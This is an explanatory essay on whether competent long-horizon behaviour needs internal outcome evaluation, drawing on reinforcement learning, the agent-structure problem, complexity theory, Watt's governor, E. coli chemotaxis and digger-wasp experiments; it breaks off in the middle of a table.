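# Can Competent Long-Horizon Behavior Arise Without Any Internal Evaluation of Outcomes?

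## What counts as evaluating an outcome inside an agent

Outcome evaluation is any process or quantity inside an agent that ranks possible results, or actions by their results, and influences what the agent does. A chess player who pictures two continuations and picks the one that wins a rook is evaluating outcomes. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked how far such evaluation is necessary, because they all study systems that reliably bring about distant results, such as a rat that crosses a maze to reach food or a program that wins a long game.

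One view is that a competent agent must evaluate outcomes. The early steps toward a delayed result usually bring no benefit by themselves, so something in the agent has to credit them with the value of that result. The opposing view is that evolution, a training process or a designer may have done the evaluating beforehand, leaving the agent with only the responses that produced the best results. These views are hard to compare because people use "evaluation" for several quite different arrangements.

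### The basic terms

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation or history, however the agent computes the action. A list of stored responses is a policy, and so is a program that plans. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, an essay on John Wentworth's question of whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like structure, uses "policy" as a neutral word for anything that may or may not turn out to be an agent inside.

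The horizon of a task is the number of steps between an action and the result that matters. Behavior is long-horizon when its success depends on taking many steps in a suitable order and the result comes late.

A world model is information inside an agent that can be used to predict the results of its actions. *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) divides such a model into transitions (turning right leads from room A to room B), outcomes (room B holds a food pellet) and utilities (how desirable a pellet is at the moment). Most work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards, merges outcomes and utilities into one reward function. The distinction between outcomes and utilities matters here because only utilities rank anything. A perfect map of where every pellet lies would not by itself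 make a rat prefer one room to another.

Search means generating and comparing possible action sequences before choosing one. It needs a world model to generate the sequences and some measure of worth to compare them. A target representation is an internal state that stands for what the agent is steering toward and that redirects its behavior when changed. The setting on a thermostat's dial is a simple example.

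### One choice at a fork

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a room with two boxes, which hold rewards of 0 and 10. The right path leads to a room with two boxes, which hold rewards of 6 and 7. The fork gives no reward, and the run ends when the agent opens a box. The best plan is to go left and open the box with the reward of 10.

Going left is good only if the agent then takes the correct second step. An agent that opened boxes at random would average 5 on the left and 6.5 on the right, so it would do better to go right. Even in a two-step task, then, the value of the first step depends on what the agent will do at the second. At least four mechanisms could produce the best plan.

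In **decision-time evaluation**, the agent uses a stored map of the rooms and the payoff of each box to compare outcomes before it moves. It follows the branches forward, finds that the best result is 10 on the left and 7 on the right, and goes left. Daw and colleagues regard this kind of search as the most straightforward strategy, but consider a full search hopeless for long sequences. With two options at every step, a ten-step task has 1,024 paths and a thirty-step task has more than a billion, so a practical search has to skip branches or use stored estimates.

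**Cached value.** The agent stores one number for each action in each situation. This number, usually written Q(s, a), is the total payoff to expect after taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on. Here Q(start, left) = 10 and Q(start, right) = 7, and the value of opening each box is its payoff. At the fork, the agent compares the two stored numbers and takes the larger, without simulating anything. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe a cached value as a scalar summary "divorced from the outcomes themselves". The 10 for "left" would be the same whether the box held food or money. So this agent evaluates outcomes, but it has no record of what going left leads to and no representation of the box.

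A set point is a reference level that a system compares with its present state in order to correct the difference. Suppose the boxes are numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with payoffs of 0, 10, 6 and 7, and the fork is at position 2.5. The agent stores the number 2. At the fork its position is too high, so it goes left. It enters the left room at 1.5, which is too low, so it moves right and opens box 2. The payoff of 10 appears nowhere in the mechanism, but the stored 2 is still a target representation, because changing it to 4 would make the agent walk to the box with a payoff of 7.

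It is debatable whether an agent evaluates outcomes when it compares its present state with a reference. One could call a smaller difference "better", but the agent doesn't compare possible results with each other. A device would be doing decision-time evaluation, one step deep, if it worked out the difference each of two moves would leave and then picked the move that left the smaller one.

Evaluation can happen entirely outside the agent. Suppose the agent has only an action table with three entries: at the fork, go left; in the left room, open box 2; in the right room, open box 4. The table doesn't rank actions or outcomes. The ranking happened when a designer calculated which actions were best, or when training or natural selection eliminated tables that led to worse outcomes.

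The common label "model-free" covers some methods that evaluate outcomes and some that do not. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines model-based methods as those that estimate transitions and rewards from data and then plan with the estimate, and model-free methods as those that learn values or policies directly. It also gives a second criterion, under which a method is model-free if it needs far less storage than the full model would. With 1,000 situations and 10 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 10 million entries, a table of action values has 10,000 and an action table has 1,000. The value table and the action table are both model-free by that criterion, though only the value table evaluates outcomes.

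### From values to actions, and not back

You can work out the policy from the Q-values by picking the action with the highest value in each situation, but not the values from the policy. "Go left" is consistent with values of 10 for left and 7 for the other action, as well as with 7.1 and 7, or 1,000 and −3.

Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that even a preference ordering leaves the underlying reward numbers undetermined. Under the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, preferences that also cover gambles determine a utility scale except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. An action table contains far less information than a preference ordering because it gives only the top choice in each situation and doesn't rank the other options.

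So an observer cannot tell whether an agent has values just by watching it go left, however often. Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two tic-tac-toe players that always make the same moves, though one searches for them and the other reads them from a giant table. An observer has to change something to tell such agents apart.

### Cutting the payoff from 10 to 2

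Let the payoff of box 2 fall to 2, and let each agent find out in whatever way its mechanism allows.

The searcher needs only the new fact about the box. It recomputes the left branch as 2, compares that with 7 and turns right on its next run.

The agent with a value table has to relearn, and the change is slow to reach the values of earlier actions. Under Q-learning, a standard model-free method, the agent moves each stored value part of the way toward a target, which is the payoff just received plus the best stored value in the next situation. Suppose it moves halfway each time and always takes the action with the higher value. On the first run after the change, it goes left and opens box 2. The value of the box drops from 10 to 6, but Q(start, left) is still 10, because the agent updated it on entering the room, before opening the box. On the second run, Q(start, left) falls to 8 and the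 value of the box to 4. On the third, Q(start, left) falls to 6, which is below 7, so the agent turns right on the fourth run, after three runs with a payoff of 2 each.

The agent with the action table goes left and collects 2 as long as nobody rewrites the table, and the set-point agent does the same.

On the first run after the change, then, the agent with the value table and the agent with the action table behave alike, and researchers often use model-free learning as a model of habit in general. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects to that practice because the worth of past outcomes entirely drives model-free learning, whereas a habit in the strict sense is independent of outcomes. The objection seems right because, although both agents at the fork ignore the change at first, the one with the value table is still choosing by a ranking, which it later corrects.

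### Whether training belongs to the agent

Defenders of evaluation can reasonably reply that something has to produce an action table, and that producing it may involve evaluating outcomes. In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue that value still plays a role in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and keep no lasting table of values. Some neuroscientists favor these methods because they seem to do without value. But after each run, a simple policy-gradient learner makes the actions it took more likely, in proportion to the total payoff that followed them. That total is a rough estimate of the action's value, which the learner uses once and then discards.

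The learner also needs it. Both first steps at the fork yield 0 immediately, so an update that used only the immediate payoff would never favor left or right. Even when the update uses the total payoff, a learner that starts out opening boxes at random is pushed toward going right, because right yields 6.5 on average and left yields 5. Left becomes the better first step only once the agent opens the 10 box on roughly seven out of ten visits.

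How much this proves depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Fox and Loewenstein count the whole algorithm as the agent, including the part that updates the policy. That is reasonable for an animal that learns all its life. It is less natural for a network whose training has ended, since the network may run for years without anything computing totals. If the question is what the agent does as it acts, then for such a network the evaluation took place outside the agent, during training.

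Some trained systems also keep an evaluator they no longer use. In actor-critic methods, one component, the critic, learns how good each situation is, and another, the actor, chooses what to do. Daw and colleagues note in their chapter that only the actor's policy determines the decisions, while the critic helps the actor learn that policy. After training, an engineer could delete the critic without changing the behavior.

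### Four tests

Four interventions help tell the arrangements apart: blocking the usual route, moving the target, changing what the outcome is worth, and altering an internal variable to see whether behavior changes with it. The table gives each agent's first response at the fork, before any relearning, assuming the searcher has received information about the change.

| Change | Searcher | Value table | Set point | Action table |
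|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock box 2 | Right, takes 7 | Left, settles for 0 | Left, stuck at box 2 | Left, stuck at box 2 |
| Swap boxes 2 and 4 | Right, takes 10 | Left, takes 7 | Left, takes 7 | Left, takes 7 |
| Cut the 10 to 2 | Right, takes 7 | Left, takes 2 | Left, takes 2 | Left, takes 2 |
| Alter an internal variable | Right, if its stored payoff for box 2 drops to 2 | Right, if Q(start, left) drops to 5 | Right, if the set point becomes 4 | Right, if the entry for the fork becomes "right" |

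**Blocking the route** shows whether the agent has an alternative, but how much it reveals depends on where the block is. If a gate visibly closes the left path at the fork, the agent with a value table picks its next-highest value and goes right, as the searcher does. The test distinguishes them only if the block is further along and the agent learns of it without walking into it. An agent can also succeed without evaluating outcomes, since a set-point agent that slides along walls will get around many obstacles.

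**Moving the target** shows whether behavior depends on information about where the target is. It does not show that the agent ranks outcomes, since even a simple robot that steers toward a lamp will follow the lamp anywhere. An agent that fails the test may still have a target that is out of date, as the set-point agent in the table does.

**Changing the value of the outcome** is the test that comes closest to the question. In the usual version, called devaluation, psychologists let an animal eat its fill of the food it has been working for, then see whether it still works for it. Daw and colleagues explain that the experimenter withholds the food during the test because the animal could otherwise learn the new value as it worked. The recent *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* also compares each mouse with itself on a day when it has filled up on a different flavor.

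Abel and Ho treat devaluation as evidence for a goal representation, and their example is water moved to a new place in a maze. Moving the water changes its location but not its worth, so an agent with a good map and a fixed liking for water would pass. The two kinds of change are better treated separately. Failing a true devaluation test does not rule out evaluation, because the value table evaluates outcomes and still fails. An action table could pass if it had separate entries for "hungry" and "full", so the test is most informative when the change in worth is new to the agent.

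**Altering an internal variable** can reveal a ranking in a system that fails the other three tests. But a change in behavior is not enough, since overwriting an action entry also changes behavior, as the bottom row of the table shows. If the variable is part of a ranking, behavior should change only when a different action comes out on top. Lowering Q(start, left) from 10 to 8 should therefore have no effect, while lowering it to 6 should make the agent turn right. A neural network could show the same pattern without ranking outcomes, because it may compute a strength for each action that has a threshold but no connection with results. Doubling every payoff and letting the agent learn again can help distinguish the two, since true action values should become 20 and 14, whereas bare action strengths need not double. An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake of relying on a number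 that tracks value closely, such as the output of a leftover critic, when changing it has no effect on what the agent does.

### Competence needs a range of conditions

In one fixed setting, almost any mechanism can look competent. The action table earns 10 on every run at the fork, the most any agent could earn. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives the less artificial example of mazes without loops, where following the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the exit without mapping the maze or comparing routes. The essay therefore measures a policy by its performance across a class of environments, which should be diverse.

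Suppose that, in the fork example, someone shuffles the four payoffs among the four boxes before each run and shows the agent the new arrangement. The searcher still earns 10 every time. The agent with the old action table still opens box 2 and averages 5.75, the same as it would earn by opening boxes at random. Its regret, the gap between its performance and the best achievable, has risen from 0 to 4.25 even though the agent hasn't changed. A larger action table, with separate entries for each of the 24 possible arrangements, would bring the regret back to 0.

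## A lookup table that acts like a planner

The enlarged action table at the fork is one case of a general result. A Markov decision problem consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. The present state contains everything needed to predict what comes next, so the best action doesn't depend on how the agent got there. If there are finitely many states and actions, one can work backward from the last step to find the best action in each state and write it down. The resulting policy is only a list of states and their actions, but it does as well as any planner could. If the task has a deadline, the list also needs a column for the number of steps left.

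In many tasks, the agent can't observe the full state. It has to choose each action based on everything it has observed so far, so the table needs a row for each possible sequence of observations. Pollett (2022), in notes for a university course, gives the whole program for such an agent: add the latest observation to the sequence, find the sequence in the table, and return the action listed there. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar machine for conversation, which stores a sensible reply to anything a person might type within a set time. Block concluded that the intelligence it showed was that of its programmers.

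The table shows that an agent can reach distant results without evaluating outcomes as it acts, but not that anyone could build such an agent. With P possible observations and T steps, the table has P + P² + … + Pᵀ rows. Ten observations and 20 steps give about 1.1 × 10²⁰ rows, which at one byte each would fill 110 million one-terabyte drives. According to Alex's Notes, a reader's notes on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, the table for chess would have 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the known universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms.

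An experimenter can't expose a complete table by blocking a route, moving the target or changing the value of an outcome, because the table has an entry for whatever the agent would observe after the change. Altering the agent's internals works better. At the fork with shuffled payoffs, the table has 72 entries, one for the fork and one for each room in each of the 24 arrangements. With a single change, reversing the searcher's comparison so that it prefers smaller payoffs, the experimenter can make it find the 0 every time. To get the same behavior from the table, the experimenter has to rewrite 40 entries: the 24 for the rooms that hold the 0, and the 16 at the fork for arrangements that put the 0 and the 10 on different sides.

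### Where the table came from

*Agent structure problem* recounts that in 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. Such an architecture has, roughly, a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. Garrabrant did not accept a giant table as a direct counterexample, because finding a good one might require a search by an agent-like architecture. A program that prints every possible table would not help, since something would still have to pick out the good one. The longer version of Garrabrant's conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to someone's attention.

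For example, to earn 10 in all 24 arrangements, the small table needs the right entry for the fork and for the room that follows, 48 entries in all. Each entry has two options, so a table filled in at random has about a one in 281 trillion (2⁴⁸) chance of being perfect. Anyone who finds a perfect table can be nearly certain that something selected it for its results.

Selection doesn't require a world model, though. Suppose a process changes one random entry at a time and keeps the change unless the average payoff falls. It will eventually arrive at a perfect table without predicting anything. The process evaluates outcomes by comparing payoffs, but it does this outside the agent. Garrabrant's conjecture could therefore be true of how the table was made without being true of the table itself.

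### Requiring the structure to be inside

John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) makes a narrower claim about the system itself. It starts from a statement by Thomas Kwa, who offered $5,000 for a precise theorem and a proof. The statement is that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very likely contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as, for example, the system grows.

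Wentworth defines search as a process that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan that achieves it. The process has to be a separate part that interacts with the rest of the system only through the goal and the plan, but it need not list actions and compare them one by one. The searcher at the fork qualifies only if it can take other goals. Wentworth does not count proofs that a system behaves as if it had such parts. A lookup table could behave that way. Theorems that recover a world model from a policy's choices have the same problem.

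Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* adds a representation of values to the world model and planning module. This representation selects the preferred outcome, which makes the conjecture one about outcome evaluation. The essay proposes taking all policies that perform well across a class of environments, discarding those with long descriptions, and asking how much agent structure the remaining ones must have. The length limit excludes lookup tables because their rows multiply with every time step, but it must be high enough to admit a real agent. Altair hopes for a formula that would give the minimum degree of agent structure from a policy's size, running time and performance, but leaves "degree of agent structure" undefined.

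### Short rules that succeed anyway

A limit on length does not rule out the wall-follower, the rule of keeping to the left-hand wall. In a maze without loops, a walker using this rule goes down each branch, around the dead end and back out, passing through any corridor at most once in each direction. With 100 corridors, the walker reaches the exit after covering at most 200 corridor lengths.

The wall-follower also does well on the four tests. If someone moves the exit, the walker still finds it, although the rule contains no information about its location. If someone blocks a corridor, the walker treats the block as a dead end and succeeds whenever a route remains. The walker behaves the same way if the exit becomes worthless. Its only internal setting is which hand it keeps on the wall, and switching hands changes the route but not the destination. So the rule solves a very large class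 of mazes without evaluating outcomes, modeling the world or representing a target. It can fail in mazes with loops, because a walker who starts beside a free-standing block of wall will circle it forever.

Commenters on Wentworth's essay suggested examples outside mazes. A pathogen released into a large population steers many distant people into coughing. A computer runs a script that waits 24 hours, then exploits an unknown flaw to take over machines across the internet. Neither contains a world model or plans. The reply was that neither steers robustly, because people develop immunity or vaccines and someone patches the flaw, whereas a planning agent would look for another flaw.

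That reply seems right about these two cases, but robustness comes in degrees. If we call every rule that succeeds without evaluation insufficiently robust, the conjecture becomes true by definition. A useful version has to specify the range of conditions first, then prove something about the internals of any system that succeeds across that range.

*robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* does this for a simple model in which a policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. A lookup table in this model has finitely many rows and one default action for every other input. As the environment grows, new combinations of starting point and goal appear that have no row in the table, so they all get the default action. A policy whose successes grow faster than those of any single repeated action therefore can't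 be a table. It must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs, and with finitely many internal states it can do that only by passing through loops.

The result lets us infer structure from behavior, but only a little. A machine that takes one action when its input ends in 0 and another when it ends in 1 has the required loops. In an environment that rewarded that rule, the machine would be robust in this sense without predicting or ranking anything.

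### A planner with no stored world model

In the same discussion, Alex Flint described a program that plans well but never stores its overall picture of the world. It starts with an arbitrary plan. In each round, it samples candidate world models and scores each by how well it fits the observations. It then adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it under each model, giving more weight to the models with better scores.

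Suppose the agent goes left at the fork with probability p, and the right path is known to yield 7. One candidate model predicts 10 on the left and has a weight of 0.8, while another predicts 2 and has a weight of 0.2. Raising p changes the expected yield by 3 per unit under the first model and by −5 under the second. The weighted average is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4, so p rises until the agent always goes left. An ordinary planner would first combine the models into an expected yield of 8.4 on the left and then subtract 7 to get the same 1.4, but Flint's program never computes the 8.4.

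The program's memory contains no record of its overall beliefs, and Flint suspected that a program could mix modeling and planning even more thoroughly. This is a good objection to Wentworth's requirement of separate parts. But the program still evaluates outcomes, since every adjustment to the plan depends on how much payoff a sampled model predicts, so it isn't an example of competence without outcome evaluation.

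Flint noted that the tangled version generally needs more computation, and thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate the two. Another example from the discussion also suggests that separation is more efficient. A computer sends out simple robots each day and builds the next day's robots to resemble those that collected the most of some resource. This selection is slow, so the designers add a network that predicts how well a robot policy will do, and search for policies with high predicted performance. The computer ranked results from the beginning, but it acquired a clear world model only when the designers wanted to speed up selection.

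### What a limit on size excludes

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) calculates how many correct answers are needed to show that a program of known length is not a lookup table. A table that stores M different inputs and M different outputs must distinguish 2M entries, so it needs at least 2M × log₂(2M) bits, even with the best possible coding. By this formula, 502 correct answers are enough to show that a 10,000-bit program isn't such a table.

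The bound overestimates the storage a policy needs. A table with its rows in a fixed order doesn't need to store the inputs, and a choice between two actions takes at most one bit per row. If the choices follow no pattern, the table for 20 steps still needs about 10²⁰ bits, far more than any ordinary program.

Knowing that a program is not a pure lookup table tells us little about what it is instead. Commenters on the post discuss mixed programs, such as one that squares the last digit of a number by extracting the digit and looking up its square in a ten-row table. One commenter said that almost all real programs are mixtures of this kind, and LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* lists a 2026 essay that describes language models as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits. A program can be short because it exploits a regularity in the right answers, and that regularity need not involve payoffs.

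### Problems whose best policies have no compact form

Some decision problems have short descriptions but, on standard assumptions, no short optimal policy. With 100 yes-or-no variables, a problem has about 10³⁰ states, but a page or two may be enough to describe how each action changes the variables. "Short" means that the size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of variables. The claim holds even if the policy can be any circuit of logic gates, which covers practically every rule that a computer can apply quickly, including neural networks.

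*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) illustrates the difficulty with a betting game. The game draws a random logical formula, which is a list of clauses about n yes-or-no variables. The agent then bets on whether any assignment of values satisfies all the clauses. A bet on "unsatisfiable" always pays 2. If the agent bets on "satisfiable", the game sets each variable by a coin toss and pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the result satisfies the formula and 1 if it doesn't.

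With 10 variables, the prize is 2,048 and each assignment has one chance in 1,024 of coming up. Betting on "satisfiable" is therefore worth 1 if no assignment works and at least 2.999 if one does. The optimal agent has to bet on "satisfiable" for exactly the satisfiable formulas, so a compact optimal policy would also be a compact way to decide satisfiability. Every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, would then have small circuits, which complexity theorists think is unlikely. Unlimited time to prepare the policy wouldn't help, because the obstacle is the size of the finished policy.

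The game has a weakness as an argument about competence, because an agent that always bet on "unsatisfiable" would lose practically nothing on average. The game draws 8n³ random clauses, or 8,000 for 10 variables, and the chance that any assignment satisfies all 8,000 is below one in 10⁴⁶⁰.

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) proves a version that also covers approximately optimal policies. The proof uses a conversation between Arthur, a verifier with limited computing time and a coin to toss, and Merlin, who has unlimited computing power and wants to convince Arthur that a statement is true. Merlin can convince him if the statement is true, but if it is false, Arthur almost always rejects it whatever Merlin does. Such conversations exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems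 that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit.

The construction turns the conversation into a decision problem. The state is the content of Arthur's memory, and the agent plays Merlin by choosing which bit to send. It is rewarded only if Arthur accepts, so the best expected reward is the probability that a perfect Merlin convinces Arthur. Suppose a small circuit could play this game within a polynomial factor of that optimum. One could connect it to a simulation of Arthur, run the conversation many times, and call the statement true if any run ended in acceptance. Together they would form a small circuit for a PSPACE problem. So if some PSPACE problem has no small circuits, no compact policy for the corresponding game gets within any polynomial factor of the optimum. Allender and colleagues add that one can choose the problem so that every compact policy does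 very badly in a substantial share of states.

### The unproved assumption

Allender and colleagues make a weaker assumption than Liberatore, because NP lies inside PSPACE and would have small circuits if PSPACE did. Nobody has proved either assumption. A proof of Liberatore's would show that P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, differs from NP, and a proof of the one Allender and colleagues make would show that P differs from PSPACE. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that there are still no good approaches to P versus NP.

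Two recent results come close without deciding the matter. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfiability takes exponential time. The new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so it disproves neither assumption. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof does not imply the same separation for circuits of logic gates. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%.

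### Compact values are no easier

The same limits apply to an agent that stores values. If a small circuit could compute the action values Q(s, a), a slightly larger one could output the action with the highest value, which would be a compact policy. So where no compact policy exists, no compact table of action values exists either. Storing only state values doesn't avoid the problem in the game with Arthur, because each action leads to at most two next states, and a small circuit could look up and average their values to get Q(s, a).

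*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) shows that, in a broad class of decision problems, small constant-depth circuits can represent the transitions and rewards, but constant-depth circuits for the optimal action values must be exponentially large. Deeper circuits might represent the same values compactly, since constant-depth circuits are weak. Small ones can't even determine whether a long list of bits contains an odd number of ones.

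Values can also be harder to store than actions. Without the bet, the agent in Liberatore's game only tosses the coins in order and receives 1 if the result satisfies the formula. The optimal policy can be written in one line. The exact value of the position before the tosses is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, and a compact circuit that computed this share would again decide satisfiability. A compact agent can therefore play this game perfectly but, on the same assumption, can't contain the exact values.

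In the original betting game, a small program can play perfectly if it has enough time. It can store the rules and work through the possible futures one at a time, which takes little memory and is a form of decision-time evaluation. It can also check the assignments one by one and use a fixed rule to choose the bet from the answer, which takes just as long but never involves representing or comparing payoffs.

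## Fixed rules in governors, bacteria, wasps and migrating birds

The wall-follower escapes mazes because its one rule suits their layout. Engineers and natural selection have produced many systems of the same kind. A steam-engine governor, a swimming bacterium, a nesting wasp and a migrating starling act over horizons from a few seconds to several months. Experimenters have interfered with all four enough to show what they depend on.

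### A governor that steadies an engine

In the late eighteenth century, James Watt adapted a device from windmills to keep a steam engine's flywheel at a steady speed while its load varied. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle and swing outward and upward as it turns faster. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. When the flywheel speeds up, the arms rise and partly close the valve, so less steam reaches the engine and the flywheel slows. When the flywheel turns too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

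At a steady speed, the balls hang a distance h = g/ω² below the hinge, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. This distance is about 25 cm at 60 turns a minute and 18 cm at 70. If the engine needs the valve opening that corresponds to 24 cm under a light load and 26 cm under a heavy load, it will settle at about 61 turns a minute under the light load and 59 under the heavy one. So the governor only keeps the speed near 60, and no part of it stores the number 60 or calculates an error. The length of the linkage acts as a set point, because changing it changes the speed.

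The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that cognitive scientists should take the governor as a model because it regulates an engine without representing anything. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and moves the valve. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the flywheel. Both accept that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so helps a system respond to it suitably.

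Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and that a correlation between the arms' angle and the flywheel's speed would not make the angle a representation of the speed. The correlation is also poor, because the arms lag behind the flywheel whenever its speed changes, even as they keep moving the valve. Van Gelder thought the deepest objection was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relation too subtle to describe as one standing in for the other.

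Bechtel answered that an explanation can rely on a representation without using the word. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into an angle, which can. The angle is a representation because the valve uses it in this way. A lag means only that the angle is sometimes wrong, as any representation can be. Bechtel cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of a radiation detector whose alarms have all been false but still stand for radiation leaks. He also sees no reason why one of two things that influence each other can't represent the other.

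Bechtel's position is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on the good regulator theorem, which people often take to say that every good controller must model what it controls. If you lift the governor's arms by hand, the valve closes even when the engine is already too slow, because the valve responds to the arm angle and not to the speed itself. But the angle represents only the engine's present speed. Even if van Gelder is wrong that the governor has no representations, the governor still regulates the engine without ranking any outcomes.

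All four tests give the same result. If the boiler pressure falls, the arms sink and the valve opens further, but once the valve is fully open the governor has no other way to raise the speed. Someone has to adjust the linkage to set a new target speed. If the mill no longer needs power, the governor keeps the engine turning at the same speed. As you raise the arms, the valve closes gradually, without the sudden switch that a ranking would produce when a different option ranked first.

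### Bacteria that climb a gradient

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two micrometers long, can reach food hundreds of body lengths away. It swims by rotating several thin filaments, each driven by a motor. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and the cell runs roughly straight for about a second. When some of the motors reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then points in a new, largely random direction. The cell cannot steer toward food, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising.

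To detect a rise, the cell needs a short memory, which it keeps in its receptors. When an attractant binds to a receptor, it inhibits an enzyme that would otherwise signal the motors to make the cell tumble. Over the next few seconds, other enzymes attach methyl groups to the receptor, which restores the signal to its usual level. The number of methyl groups therefore reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, and the signal stays low only if the concentration has risen since. In effect, the cell compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before it.

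A small bias in run length is enough to move a cell toward the source. Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometers per second, its runs last 1.5 seconds toward the source and 1 second away from it, and each tumble takes 0.1 seconds. One run in each direction, with a tumble after each, takes 2.7 seconds and brings the cell 30 − 20 = 10 micrometers closer. The cell gets a millimeter closer in about 200 runs, or four and a half minutes.

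This cell arguably evaluates outcomes. The change in concentration is a result of its current run, and it prolongs runs with good results and cuts bad ones short. That fits the definition of ranking an action by its result, at least over the last few seconds. But the cell has no estimate of how much food lies ahead or how far away it is. It does not need one because diffusion makes the attractant weaker with distance from its source. The concentration at each point therefore acts as something like a cached value, and the cell only has to detect whether it is rising. The method fails where the concentration does not rise steadily toward the richest source. A cell near a weak source tends to stay there even if a much richer one lies beyond a dip in concentration.

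So the cell evaluates a local change, and natural selection has determined which chemicals count as good. In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* mutants that cannot use the sugar galactose still swim toward it. This is close to a devaluation test, which the cell fails. *E. coli* also has a receptor that responds to changes in the cell's own energy production. Those changes are a better guide to how good a place is for the cell, but the cell still compares only the present with the recent past.

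When the source moves, the cell changes course as soon as the gradient changes. A cell that hits an obstacle tumbles and eventually leaves in another direction, much as it would in open water. Altering the cell's memory has the clearest effect. Mutants that cannot add methyl groups hardly ever tumble, those that cannot remove them tumble almost constantly, and both climb gradients poorly.

### Wasps that respond to the work already done

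Building a wasp nest takes far longer than a bacterium's climb, and many of the nest's parts are useless until others are in place. In the mid-1990s, Guy Theraulaz and Eric Bonabeau showed in simulations that builders can produce such structures without a plan. Their simulated wasps moved at random on a three-dimensional grid and sensed only the cells around them. A wasp added a brick whenever the bricks in those cells matched an arrangement on a stored list. The wasps did not communicate or remember what they had built. Most lists produced shapeless heaps, but a few produced structures that resembled real nests, with combs stacked in layers.

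A simpler example is a builder that puts a blue brick to the right of any red one, a green brick to the right of any blue one, and a red brick on top of any green one. Starting from a single red brick, it will build a staircase of any length. With bricks of only one color, the three situations would look alike and the builder would put bricks in the wrong places. In the successful lists in the simulations, too, the arrangements produced at one stage did not trigger the actions of another.

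The builder has no picture of the finished staircase, though an observer who saw it make a repair might conclude that it did. If someone removes a green brick, the blue brick beside it prompts the builder to replace it, but if someone removes the original red brick, the builder never fills the gap, because that brick never sat on a green one. Moving the original brick before work starts moves the whole staircase. The builder also keeps building if nobody needs a staircase, and changing "on top of" to "under" in its last rule makes the staircase descend.

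### The digger wasp and the moved cricket

The evidence for a better-known example of a fixed rule in wasps is much weaker. A female digger wasp paralyzes a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In the popular version, she did this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of mindless behavior that looks intelligent.

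Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times. But he also described a colony of the same species in which the wasps dragged the cricket straight into the burrow, some after only two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham got a similar result, which a popular biology book of 1931 reported right after Fabre's forty repetitions. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who listed that book among his references, retold the story in 1963 without the Peckhams' result, and cognitive scientists copied his version.

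Keijzer also collected later trials by Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann, some of them with wasps that hunt caterpillars or grasshoppers.

| Observer | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | *Sphex flavipennis* | 40 repetitions by one wasp; only a few in another colony |
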